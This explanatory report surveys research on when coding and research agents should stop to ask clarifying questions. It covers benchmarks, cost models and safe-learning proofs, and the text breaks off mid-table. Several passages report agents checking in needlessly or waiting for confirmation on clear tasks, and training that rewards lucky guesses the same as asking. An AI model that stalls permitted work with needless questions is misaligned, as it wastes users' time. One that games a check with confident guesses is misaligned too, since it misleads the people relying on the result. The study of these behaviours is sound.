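# When long-running coding and research agents should stop and ask

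## What a mid-task check-in is and why its timing matters

A coding or research agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands, searching for information, and writing code or text. It looks at the result of each step before choosing the next. A check-in is when the agent stops or sends a message to get something from a person, such as a missing fact, a decision or permission. The agent can ask all its questions before it starts work (up-front asking) or ask them after it has started (mid-task asking).

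Companies and researchers give agents conflicting advice about when to check in, and for a long time nobody had much data. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), no earlier work had measured how the value of an answer to an agent's question changes during a task.

### A long task with something missing

According to *Prompting*, a page in OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent Codex, Codex calls the model, carries out the actions in the model's output (file reads, file edits, calls to other tools) and repeats this until the task is complete or the user cancels. The scaffold is the code that runs this loop, together with the prompts and any extra models around the main one. The trajectory is the full sequence of actions. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "long-horizon" for tasks that take dozens to hundreds of actions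 in a row, where a person is available but takes effort to reach. The loop can run without that person after the first message, but the model can choose to ask the user a question, like any other action, if the scaffold has a tool for it.

This report uses an example from Gulati and colleagues throughout. A user asks an agent for a quarterly report, and the agent spends 30 actions building a table on calendar quarters before it becomes clear that the user meant fiscal quarters, the quarters of the company's accounting year. For a retailer whose fiscal year starts in February, the first quarter runs from February to April, so every total in the table adds up the wrong months. The agent could have avoided this error by asking at its second action which kind of quarter the user meant.

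The request for the report is an underspecified task, meaning that its instructions leave out something the agent needs to complete it correctly. "Use fiscal quarters" is a hidden requirement, one that the instructions don't state but the user or a set of tests will apply. *HIL-BENCH* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) calls such a gap a blocker and plants 1,131 of them in 300 coding and database tasks. Of these blockers, 42% are missing values, such as the definition of "quick" in a question about "quick pit stops". Another 36% are phrases with several valid readings, and 22% are instructions that contradict each other.

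Pu and colleagues instead sort gaps by content: the goal (what to deliver), a constraint (rules and thresholds), an input (which data to use) or context (knowledge of the business). These categories are only a rough guide, since the fiscal calendar could plausibly be a constraint or context. Their test of whether a gap matters is more useful. They deleted information from tasks, ran agents on each task several times, and separated the tasks into those where the agents always failed, those where results varied, and those where the agents reliably worked out the missing information. For example, leaving out the word "fiscal" does no harm if the company's fiscal year starts in January.

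### Whether, what and when

An agent that is missing information must decide whether the gap is worth a person's time, what to ask, and when to ask it. A specific question such as "calendar or fiscal quarters?" gets a usable answer, but "can you tell me more about the report?" may not. An agent can ask a necessary, well-worded question and still waste an afternoon of work if it waits until action 30 to ask.

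Much of the research concerns the first two decisions. *CONTRA* (2026), a method for choosing questions in code generation, aims to ask the user only when the agent needs input, and to discard questions that are irrelevant or that the requirements already answer. Gulati and colleagues keep the answer's content fixed and vary only when it arrives.

Check-ins come in two kinds. A clarifying question asks for missing information about what the person wants. An approval request asks for permission to take a planned step, such as overwriting last quarter's file on a shared drive. Designers often use the same channel for both. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), which applies coding-agent practices to robots, gives the agent a single tool for asking and waiting. The agent uses it to ask which of two lookalike objects to choose, to confirm a borderline action, or to get permission to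 touch something personal. A separate tool sends notices, which are not check-ins because the agent neither waits for a reply nor gets one.

The two kinds pose very different timing problems. An approval request belongs just before the step that needs approval, and ordinary code can detect that step. OpenAI's Codex, for example, has an approval policy that requires the agent to ask before it leaves its sandbox (the closed environment it works in), uses the network or runs a command outside a trusted set. A clarifying question has no such marker, because the agent can assume calendar quarters without first running a command that reveals the assumption.

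### Too early and too late

An agent that asks too early may ask something it could have answered itself. A question about fiscal dates, for example, may be answered by the headings of last year's reports in the same folder. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, mention a developer whose coding agents ask about intended behaviour when the tests or the issue history already settle it. Pu and colleagues note that a question makes the person switch attention and holds up the work until they reply, and that too many questions reduce the user's trust. When one person oversees several agents, a needless question can also delay the answer to a necessary one. Wang and colleagues show two Codex agents waiting for the same person. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day in a sales report, and the other whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

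Some gaps are also invisible at the start. "Quarterly report" looks like a complete request until the agent opens the sales database and finds a column for the fiscal period next to the date. Trinh and colleagues tested this on their database tasks with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. With full access to the databases, the model asked questions about 61% of the blockers. When it had only the tool for asking questions, the share fell to 11%. The drop was smallest for contradictions, since these often appear in the text of the request. The researchers had designed the tasks so that gaps would surface during the work, so the overall drop confirms that the design worked and that such gaps can exist, but it doesn't show how common they are in ordinary requests.

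*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined real conversations between clients and freelancers on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. When requirements emerged after the initial request, an average of 69% of them appeared in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came later. Li and colleagues caution that the timestamps do not show when anyone started coding.

The problem with a late question is simpler. The agent has already built on its guess. Finding the database and loading the transactions are the same under either calendar, but grouping the sales by quarter, drawing the charts and writing two paragraphs about third-quarter growth all depend on the guess. An answer at action five requires almost no rework. If the answer comes at action 30 and the guess was wrong, the agent has to regroup, redraw and rewrite, and it may overlook a sentence that still refers to the old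 totals. If it has already emailed the report to the board, an answer can't undo that.

An agent does not always have to stop when it asks, though. In Wang and colleagues' model, it can submit a question early and keep working on whatever does not depend on the reply. It can also keep looking for the answer itself and withdraw the question if it finds one first. The reporting agent could ask about the quarters at action two and clean the transaction data while it waits. This removes much of the delay, but the person still has to read and answer the question.

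### Three answers

Li and colleagues want the agent to settle all its questions before it starts building. Their benchmark consists of 100 tasks based on Upwork jobs that each paid at least $4,000. The agent may look through the supplied files and question a simulated client (a language model that holds the full requirements) over several rounds. Then the conversation closes and the agent builds the software alone. They chose this order because development takes a long time and clients may be unable to keep giving feedback throughout. OpenAI's Codex has a Plan mode that follows the same order, in which the agent gathers context and asks clarifying questions before it implements anything. In both cases, the agent can read the available material before it asks.

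Trinh and colleagues hold that an agent should ask when it discovers a gap in its knowledge. They call this skill selective escalation, which means recognising in the middle of a task that neither exploration nor inference will close the gap, and taking it to someone who knows more. The agent asks a targeted question, uses the answer and carries on. They call asking every question before starting a "degenerate strategy", and they designed their benchmark to defeat it. Li and colleagues, however, adopt nearly the same procedure of asking up front as a principle.

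Part of the disagreement comes from the groups' different assumptions about when the user is available. The client in *SWE-Clar* is unavailable once building starts, while the simulated colleague in HiL-Bench is available at every step and replies immediately. Someone who delegates a task and goes into a two-hour meeting is closer to the client.

OpenAI mostly advises developers to have agents carry on. Its guide *Using GPT-6.2* suggests this text for the agent's prompt: "Make reasonable, reversible assumptions to carry work forward and state them". The agent should stop only if the scope of the task changes significantly, if it is concretely blocked, if a decision belongs to the user, or if the next action is irreversible or destructive. An earlier prompt, in the *Codex Prompting Guide*, more bluntly rules out ending a turn with clarifications "unless truly blocked". Under this policy, a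 user who wanted fiscal quarters receives a report on calendar quarters that states this assumption, asks for fiscal quarters, and gets a new version. If the rebuild takes ten minutes, this may well be the outcome that takes the least time and effort for everyone.

Flagging an assumption only helps if the agent recognises that it made one and the user reads the line that states it. Asking at the right moment requires the same ability to recognise assumptions, so an agent that never considered fiscal quarters will neither ask about them nor flag them.

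*Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, says Claude should ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity". It also criticizes checking in more than necessary on simple agentic tasks, but does not specify when during a task Claude should ask.

### Why passing tests does not teach asking

Agents left to decide for themselves often ask rarely or late, and one likely cause is how developers train them. In reinforcement learning on automatically tested tasks, the model attempts a task many times and a program checks each result. SWE-Bench Pro, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, uses this kind of check. As Pu and colleagues explain, tests that failed before the repair must now pass, and those that passed before must still pass. In training, an attempt that meets the standard earns a reward, and the algorithm makes the actions in rewarded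 attempts more likely. The instructions are meant to be complete and nobody is there to answer questions, so asking uses up a step without improving the chance of passing. Training therefore includes no attempts that succeeded because the agent asked.

Deleting a requirement from the instructions does not fix this by itself. Suppose a developer removes the word "fiscal" from a batch of reporting tasks, still provides no one to ask, and the tests expect fiscal quarters in four tasks out of ten. An agent that always guesses calendar quarters passes the other six, and training reinforces that guess. Trinh and colleagues make the same complaint about benchmarks, where a lucky guess scores as well as asking. Adding a simulated person to answer questions helps only if asking carries a penalty. Otherwise, an agent loses nothing by asking about everything.

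Trinh and colleagues extend the argument to training on preferences, in which people or models rate the agent's answers, and maintain that this does not penalise confident work on the wrong problem either. That claim seems weaker, since a rater who knows she wanted fiscal quarters can mark the report down. Developers also shape behaviour in other ways. Anthropic, for example, states that its constitution plays a crucial role in training. Some models do habitually check in after training. OpenAI warns developers that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear, and it suggests prompts partly to suppress this. So agents trained without a reward for asking can still ask, but when they do depends on the rest of their training.

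### A rule in the scaffold or a learned decision

Developers can also set the timing of check-ins from outside the model. Codex's approval policy does this for permissions, and Plan mode does it for clarifying questions by giving them their own phase. A line in the prompt such as "unless truly blocked" is a looser rule, because the model still has to judge what counts as blocked. Anthropic argues that rules in general are predictable and make violations easy to spot, but that they fail in situations their writers did not foresee and make most sense where errors are severe. By that reasoning, a fixed rule to ask first is better suited to deleting a database than to choosing a calendar.

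Timing is learned when training on the consequences of asking and not asking has shaped when the model chooses to ask. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* leaves the timing to the model as "a tool choice like any other", but does not train the model to choose well. End-to-end training would go further, because the developer trains the agent's own model on whole tasks and it learns when to ask along with searching, editing and everything else.

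Some projects train part of this. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a module trained to write clarifying questions for software tasks, while the rest of the pipeline stays fixed. *SpeakRL* (2025) uses rewards for both when and what to ask, but in goal-oriented dialogues, where a late answer leaves no half-finished codebase to repair.

The reporting agent example shows roughly what success would look like. If the company's records didn't show its accounting year, the agent would ask about the quarters before grouping any sales. If the project folder contained a finance manual, it would read the manual and ask nothing. If it found the fiscal column only at action 12, it would ask then, before building anything more on its old guess. An agent that always asked at action two would be right to ask then in the first case, but it would interrupt someone needlessly in the second, and in the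 third it would ask ten actions before it had any sign that there was something to ask.

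## What mathematical models predict about when to ask

The quarterly report suggests asking before building on a guess, as a rule of thumb. It doesn't show how fast an answer loses value, or when an agent should first try to find the answer on its own. Two groups of researchers have modeled these questions mathematically, and a third has worked out how often a learner must ask if one mistake can ruin everything.

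### How fast an answer loses value

Gulati and colleagues start from the work the agent has already done. Let V(t) be the value of an answer that arrives after t actions, for instance the increase in the agent's chance of getting the task right. Let C(t), the commitment, be the share of those t actions that depend on the missing fact. The model is one inequality:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

The answer can still have its full value if no action so far depends on the missing fact, but at most half if half of the actions do, because the model treats those actions as impossible to undo. The true value can be lower than these limits.

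Suppose the reporting agent gets the report right 30% of the time if it never learns which quarters the user meant, and 90% of the time if it knows from the start, so V(0) is 0.6. The choice of calendar affects every action except the first four. After five actions, C is 1/5 and the limit on V is 0.48. After eight actions, C is 4/8 and the limit is 0.30. From the fourth action on, the limit after t actions is V(0) × 4/t, so it halves every time t doubles.

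Gulati and colleagues predict this steep early fall when the goal is missing, because the goal determines the approach, which shapes nearly everything after it. They expect the same when context is missing.

A missing input should behave differently, because it affects only the steps that use the data and the agent can work out part of it by exploring. In this case, commitment is predicted to grow roughly in a straight line. Suppose the user hasn't said which of two tables lists the returned goods, and C(t) rises by two percentage points per action. With the same V(0) of 0.6, the two cases compare as follows.

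| Actions completed | Calendar: share dependent | Calendar: limit on value | Table: share dependent | Table: limit on value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 30 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.24 |

An agent that is missing a constraint may also have to repair its work, because it may not notice the rule until it has broken it. Gulati and colleagues describe a budget report that should give all figures in thousands. An agent that learns this halfway through tries to rescale its finished tables and sometimes introduces rounding errors. If the answer can raise the chance of an acceptable report by at most 0.30 at that point, but a clumsy conversion lowers it by 0.35, the late answer does net harm. The researchers' argument allows for this outcome, but they test a milder hypothesis, that repairs cancel only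 part of the answer's value.

C(t) is the share of actions so far that are dependent, so it can fall even when the agent has undone nothing. If an agent does ten dependent actions and then ten independent ones, C falls from 1 to 0.5. The line for inputs is also straight only if dependent actions become more frequent. In the example, there are two in the first ten actions, six in the next ten and ten in the last ten. If one action in three were dependent throughout, C would stay near one third and the limit would hardly move. Dividing by the length of the whole task instead would fix both problems, but it would also turn the goal curve into a straight line, steeper than the one for inputs.

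The assumption that committed actions are lost matters more. It holds for an email to the board, but not for a draft table. If the agent can rebuild the report in ten minutes, an answer at action 30 still gets the user a correct report, and the limit of 0.08 is far too low. The model better describes agents that run out of actions or revise badly. Gulati and colleagues' own measurements, which a later section covers, clearly show the steep fall for goals on only one of three benchmarks.

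In the model, it is also always best for the agent to ask immediately, because asking carries no penalty and the answer is worth most at the start.

### Searching, asking and working in the meantime

Wang and colleagues add that an agent has reason to wait before asking because it might find the answer itself. Their model divides time into periods, each long enough for one search of the records or one unit of work that doesn't need the missing fact. The agent can do either while it waits for a reply. The task is finished when the work is done and the agent has found or been told the fact.

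The model assigns a penalty to each period of delay (w), each search (c), notifying the person (κ, kappa) and the person's effort in answering (η, eta). The person is free in any given period with probability a. The researchers choose the penalties as inputs; a later section covers measurements of how much interruptions actually burden people.

The agent doesn't know whether the records contain the answer. They do with probability p, and if they do, each search finds it with probability α (alpha). After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

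q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

For example, if p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the records contain the answer in 60 of 100 tasks. The first search finds it in 30, a success rate of 0.30. The records contain the answer in 30 of the remaining 70 tasks, and the second search finds it in 15, a rate of 15/70, or 0.21. The rates for the third and fourth searches are 0.14 and 0.08. The rate falls because each failed search makes it more likely that the records don't contain the answer.

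An agent with no other work left can follow a simple policy, which Wang and colleagues prove is optimal. It searches until it reaches a set number of failures and then asks. While the question is open and the person is busy, it keeps searching as long as

q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

The term in brackets is what a successful search saves at that point, which is the person's effort in answering and an average wait of 1/a periods. Suppose w and η are 1, each search carries a penalty of 0.1, and the person is free half the time (a = 0.5). A success then saves 1 + 2 = 3. After four failures, the next search has a 4.3% chance of success, so its expected saving is 0.13. This is more than the penalty, so the agent searches again. After five failures, the expected saving falls to 0.07, and the agent waits instead.

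The number of failed searches before the agent asks depends on κ, the penalty for notifying the person. At κ = 1.5 the agent asks immediately and searches while it waits. It asks after one failed search at κ = 3, three at κ = 8, and six at κ = 60. At κ = 60 it searches longer before asking than it would afterwards, because a success before asking avoids a penalty that the agent can't recover once it has sent the question.

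Wang and colleagues show that an agent can have more reason to ask first when it has other work left. Suppose a single search settles whether the records contain the answer, with a 50% chance that they do. A search costs 0.1, the other three costs are 1, and the person is again free half the time. With no work left, the agent's average cost is 3.10 if it searches first and 3.30 if it asks first. With one unit of work left, the average cost is 3.60 if it searches first and 3.55 if it asks first. Asking first becomes better because a search uses up a period that the agent could have spent working, whereas the person can answer while the agent works. The agent should therefore ask about the fiscal calendar now if it still has transactions to clean, and check the project folder first if it has already cleaned them.

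The saving in this example is only about 1.4%, and the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. When Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches, an extra unit of work raised the expected number of human answers in at least 88% of the settings they examined. Letting agents withdraw questions can also increase the number of answers while lowering the total cost, because an agent loses less by asking early. The researchers conclude that asking few questions is weak evidence that an agent uses people's attention well.

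The model doesn't let the agent guess, although OpenAI's guidance mostly recommends guessing. Wang and colleagues list this omission among the model's limitations. As a rough calculation, suppose the agent with no other work can guess and finish in one period, at a cost of 1, and is wrong 30% of the time. If finding and repairing a wrong guess adds a cost of R, the average cost of guessing is 1 + 0.3R, which is lower than the 3.10 for searching whenever R is below 7. So guessing may be the best choice when mistakes are easy to find and repair, but the model's advice stands when they aren't.

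The model also treats every answer as correct, whether it comes from a person or from the records. Finding an outdated finance manual would count as a successful search, and the agent would build the report on last year's calendar.

### Several agents sharing one person

Wang and colleagues prove that when several agents need the same person, no priority score based only on each question's own task, such as the task's urgency, always gives the optimal order for answering the questions.

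The counterexample has three agents with no other work left and a person who answers one question per period. Each period of delay adds a penalty of 4 for agent A, 1 for agent B and 0.5 for agent C. A search has a 75% chance of finding A's answer and a 10% chance of finding B's, while only the person can answer C's question. With just A and B, the person should answer A first, for a total expected penalty of 6.10 against 6.14. Adding C makes it better to answer B first, for 7.36 against 7.65.

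Nothing about A or B has changed. If the person answers A first, B's search will probably fail, and B and C will both have to wait for attention. If the person answers B first, A will probably find its own answer, which leaves the person free for C. A score computed from each task alone would have to rank A above B in one case and below it in the other.

Solving the whole problem exactly becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows, so Wang and colleagues propose the Pairwise Coordination Policy (PCP). For every pair of tasks, a program computes the lowest cost when the two share one person and subtracts their cost when each has its own person, which gives the extra cost of sharing. If the person is free half the time and two stalled tasks cost 4 and 1 per period of delay, the task that costs 1 waits two extra periods on average, so the extra cost is 2. PCP estimates future costs by adding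 up the costs of the single tasks and the extra costs of all the pairs. Each period, it picks the plan with the lowest total of immediate and estimated future cost.

They tested PCP on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each, small enough to compute the true optimum.

| Policy | Average cost above optimum | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| PCP | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| Same method, ignoring the price of sharing | 1.24% | 21.0% |
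| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 236.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% |

Most of the improvement over the crude rules comes from weighing whether to search or ask on each task. Also accounting for the fact that the tasks share one person's time saved only another 1.1% on average in these small cases. It matters more in larger cases, where the saving rose from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

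All these cases follow the model's assumptions, and PCP receives the true probabilities. With wrong probabilities, its average gap on a subset of 144 cases rose from 0.10% to at most 0.74%, but the largest gap in a single case was 10.3%. When the policies underestimated how often the person was free, the version that ignored sharing did better than PCP. A real deployment would have to estimate the chance that an old email thread contains the fiscal calendar, and it isn't obvious how to do that well.

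Wang and colleagues also ran a case study with agents that used a language model, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol. Each agent had to choose among four suppliers and find the cheapest one that could deliver within a time limit, but the request didn't state the limit. A search returned six documents, including outdated revisions and requirements for other purchases. A script simulated the person. PCP had the lowest average cost in three of the four settings and tied with two other policies in the fourth.

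Its largest advantage over the version that ignored sharing was 11.2%, when the person was free a quarter of the time and searches were expensive. This result is weak evidence on its own, because each setting had only ten groups of tasks and the standard deviation was 27.2%, but the model had predicted a similar advantage of 9.4%.

The agents chose correctly in all 640 purchases, recognised all 91 successful searches and rejected all 276 sets of documents that lacked the answer. But the scheduling program decided when each agent would search, work or submit its question. The case study is therefore decent evidence about managing a queue, but it didn't test whether a language model can judge when a question is worth asking.

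### How often a learner must ask to avoid catastrophe

In both models so far, a mistake does limited harm. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study irreparable mistakes in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025. A learner faces a long series of situations, and in each one it either acts alone or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. The chance of getting through the whole series is the product of each action's chance of avoiding catastrophe, so small risks add up quickly. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

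The learner never observes these probabilities and has to learn from the mentor alone. Plaut and colleagues want the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks to approach zero, as the series gets longer.

In general, no method can guarantee that a learner will avoid catastrophe while its rate of asking falls to zero. In the worst case, such a learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections and chooses the right action for each independently, so the learner learns nothing about one section by asking about another. If it asks far fewer questions than there are sections, it has to guess in most of them, and it guesses wrong about half the time.

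Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but the learner makes many of them. At the steepest risk the proof allows, a learner with 10,000 steps, 1,000 sections and 100 questions survives about 32% of the time. With 100 million steps, a million sections and 10,000 questions, it survives about four times in a million.

Gulati and colleagues cite this paper as proof that agents must keep asking at a constant rate or risk catastrophe, but that is only half of the result. Plaut and colleagues also prove that the rate can fall to zero safely under certain conditions:

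- Advice carries over between similar situations. If the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one, and the possible loss grows in proportion to the distance between them. They call this local generalization.
- The mentor follows a fixed policy from a class that the learner knows, and the class is simple enough to learn. Technically, it needs a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes an opponent who picks the situations can force on a learner. A finite VC dimension, a looser measure of how varied the policies are, is enough if the situations are somewhat random, so that an opponent can't keep choosing the hardest ones.
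- The learner can measure how far a new situation is from those it has already asked about.

Under these conditions, the learner keeps a weighted set of candidate policies, asks the mentor at random now and then, and lowers the weight of candidates that disagree with the mentor. These random questions keep mistakes rare. To keep each mistake small, the learner also asks whenever it is considering an action that the mentor has not chosen in a similar enough situation.

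However, the rate of asking falls very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the number of questions over T steps grows roughly as T to the power (4n+1)/(4n+2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 100,000 questions in a million steps when n is 1, and about 720,000 when n is 10. These are upper bounds, so a learner might need fewer questions. But a coding agent's situation includes a request, a repository and everything it has done so far, which would take far more than ten numbers to describe.

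Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to settings where the learner's actions change what it faces next, some changes are permanent, and the learner must earn a high reward as well as avoid disaster. They prove that its average reward shortfall relative to the mentor and its rate of asking can both fall to zero, again assuming local generalization and a learnable class of policies. Their improved bound for avoiding catastrophe still allows about 530,000 questions in a million steps when n is 10.

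The proofs assume a mentor who replies immediately and never tires of being asked. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so a learner with a careless mentor may end up about as careless. The learner in effect asks "what would you do here?", which is closer to getting approval for an action than to asking which calendar a company uses. The result therefore seems most relevant to steps such as deleting files or changing a live database.

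### The gap the agent has to notice

Wang and colleagues assume that the agent knows exactly which fact it lacks. Gulati and colleagues start from a fact that someone has already identified as missing, so neither model can show whether a real agent would notice that a fact was missing.

Plaut and colleagues come closer, because their learner has to detect when a situation is unfamiliar. But a request can seem familiar even when it differs in a way that matters. Suppose an agent has handled "send me the quarterly report" for fifty companies that use the calendar year, and the next company's accounting year starts in February. Unless the agent's measure of similarity includes the accounting year, the agent will treat the new request as familiar and won't ask.

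Plaut and colleagues give a medical example of this problem. If the risk of cancer jumped for any spot on an X-ray larger than 3 mm, then spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm would not really be similar, and a good description of the situation would distinguish them. The learner needs a reliable signal that a situation is unfamiliar, though it doesn't need the description itself. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that providing this signal is "far from trivial", and their proofs assume it is available. We can only learn whether language models have anything like it by watching what they do when a request leaves something out.

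## How often and when agents ask if left to decide

Researchers can test whether agents ask by taking a task that models can already solve, removing something from the instructions, and giving the agent a way to ask for it. Several groups have done this with coding, database and office tasks. Most of the agents they tested miss many of the gaps, but the rates vary so much with the prompt and the type of task that no single figure describes a model.

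### Telling a complete issue from an incomplete one

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) starts from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues (reports of bugs or missing features) from 12 Python projects. Human reviewers had already removed issues too vague to solve. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each issue as a summary that conveyed the general problem but left out details an agent would need to fix it. The median summary kept about a sixth of the original's words. One summary describes a method that fails on byte input in Python 3 but omits the method's name.

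The agents worked in three settings. In the full setting, they got the complete issue and the developers' comments on it. In the hidden setting, they got only the summary. In the interaction setting, they got the summary and could question a simulated user. GPT-4o also played this user, with access to the complete issue, the comments and a list of the files that needed changing.

To test whether models notice missing information, the researchers randomly gave each agent either a complete issue or a summary and let it decide whether to ask. An ideal agent would ask about every summary and no complete issue. The mild prompt told the agent to ask if anything was unclear, and the strong one told the agent that its success depended on having all the details.

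| Model | Mild prompt: asked about complete issues | Mild prompt: asked about summaries | Strong prompt: asked about complete issues | Strong prompt: asked about summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 56% | 3% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 19% | 36% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 3% | 6% | 34% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 30% | 69% | 4% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 43% | 93% | 94% |
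| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 with the strong prompt did best, making the right choice for 89% of issues. Llama 3.1 70B asked about nearly everything under the same prompt, so its questions don't show whether anything was missing. Deepseek-v2 nearly stopped asking when the prompt encouraged it to ask, for no obvious reason. Qwen 3 Coder, which is about as good as Sonnet 4 at solving complete issues, never asked.

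These figures cover only an agent's first three turns. Vijayvargiya and colleagues chose that cutoff because models that don't engage early rarely recover. But an agent that read code for 20 turns and then asked a good question would count as having missed the gap.

In another experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues made asking compulsory. The prompt told the agent that the user was holding details back and allowed it at most three rounds of questions. Every model resolved significantly more issues than it had from the summary alone. The largest relative gain was 74%, equivalent to going from 23% of issues resolved to 40%. Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the resolve rate it had with complete issues, Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. The Sonnet 4 figure needs some caution because the paper gives its resolve rate with questions as under 50% in one place and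 over 60% in another.

The answers were useful, but a user wouldn't see the 74% gain just by giving an agent a way to ask, because the models didn't ask about most issues when they weren't forced to.

The summaries are also vaguer than most bad requests. The researchers found that real issues rejected from SWE-Bench as too vague had more code snippets, error messages and steps for reproducing the bug. This probably inflates the gain from asking, because the user has more to tell. It also makes the poor detection look worse, because so much missing information should be easy to notice.

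### Prompts and tasks change the rate

Pu and colleagues removed less information from the instructions. A language model marked each piece of information, labelled it as goal, constraint, input or context, and deleted one or two pieces per task. For example, a payroll task lost the sentence that told the agent to calculate each employee's total earnings, but still asked for a spreadsheet with a "Total Earnings" column. The 285 incomplete tasks came from three benchmarks: 100 from SWE-Bench Pro, 100 from MCP-Atlas, whose short tasks use outside tools and services, and 85 from TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software company. The agents could question a simulated user that knew the original instructions.

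Gulati and colleagues used some of the same TheAgentCompany tasks for 300 free-running sessions, in which the model alone decided whether and when to ask. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each ran 100 sessions on versions of seven tasks. The table gives the share of attempts in which the agent asked at least one question. The last column comes from these sessions, and the other columns come from Pu and colleagues.

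| Model | SWE-Bench Pro | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | TheAgentCompany, free-running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 97% | 87% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 73% | 79% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | not tested | 73% | 48% | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 63% | 18% | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 50% | 32% | 0% |

Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79% of attempts in one study and 23% in the other, on tasks from the same source. The prompt may explain much of the difference. Pu and colleagues told their agents that the task might be missing critical information and to use the tool to ask for it, so their rates are better read as how often agents ask after a warning. Even with this warning, three of the four models tested on SWE-Bench Pro asked in 12% of attempts or fewer.

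Trinh and colleagues suggest that the rates are low on software because models have learned a lot about general engineering practice, so they fill a gap with a common pattern, even when it is wrong for the project. They have fewer familiar patterns to use when a question is about a company's own database.

This kind of guessing often works. With nobody to ask, Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% of the incomplete tasks on SWE-Bench Pro, and GPT-5.2 solved 69%. When the models could ask, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 79%, but asking raised GPT-5.2 to 91%. (These figures are for pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds.) GPT-5.2 gained most on the 31 tasks where the missing information was essential, rising from 0% to 71%, while Sonnet 4.5 rose from 45% to 48%.

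A sentence or two about the user can also change how many questions an agent asks. Pu and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 several descriptions of the user and ran it 300 times with each. It asked 266 questions when the prompt described a user sitting in on the session and waiting to help, and 124 when the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. The answers raised the agent's average score on intermediate goals by 26 points with the waiting user and 17 with the executive, so fewer than half as many questions produced about two thirds of the benefit.

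Prompting GPT-5.2 to write an explicit plan mainly increased unnecessary questions. On tasks where the missing information was essential, the share of attempts with a question barely changed, from 74% to 77%. On tasks that agents could reliably solve without it, the share rose from 58% to 88%. There were only 15 of these easier tasks, but the result suggests that a planning step alone isn't enough to make agents ask the right questions.

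### Scoring the questions as well as the result

An agent could do well in these studies by asking about everything. Trinh and colleagues built HiL-Bench to penalise needless questions as well as failure to ask. Half of its 300 tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro and half from BIRD, a set of questions that an agent answers by writing database queries. Human annotators planted three to five blockers in each task. For example, one question is about overcrowded schools, but neither the question nor the database defines overcrowding.

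The agent sends its questions through a tool called ask_human. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, compares each question with the list of planted blockers. If the question targets a blocker, the tool returns the exact missing detail. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question". According to human labels, 97% of the questions the tool accepted were valid, and it accepted 91% of the valid ones.

The main score, Ask-F1, combines precision, which is the share of questions that hit a blocker, with recall, which is the share of blockers that the agent resolved by asking:

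Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the quarterly report has four gaps: the calendar, the currency, the treatment of returned goods and the definition of a large customer. An agent asks five questions, three of which address different gaps. Its precision is 3/5 and its recall is 3/4, so its Ask-F1 is 0.9/1.35, or 0.67. An agent that asks only one question, and a good one, has perfect precision but a recall of 1/4, which gives 0.40. An agent that asks 50 questions and covers all four gaps has perfect recall but a precision of 4/50, which gives 0.15. A plain average would have given these last two agents 0.63 and 0.54, but Ask-F1 stays low unless precision and recall are both reasonably high.

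HiL-Bench's score doesn't depend on when the agent asks. A question about fiscal quarters earns the same credit at action two as at action 30, after the agent has built the wrong table. The tool also credits each question with at most one blocker, so an agent that combines four questions into one gets only one answer. A busy person might prefer one combined message to four interruptions, but the benchmark gives more credit for asking separately.

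Trinh and colleagues first tested four models, both with all the missing details supplied and with only the tool for asking about them. In the pass rates, a task again counts as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model and tasks | Pass rate, full information | Pass rate, must ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
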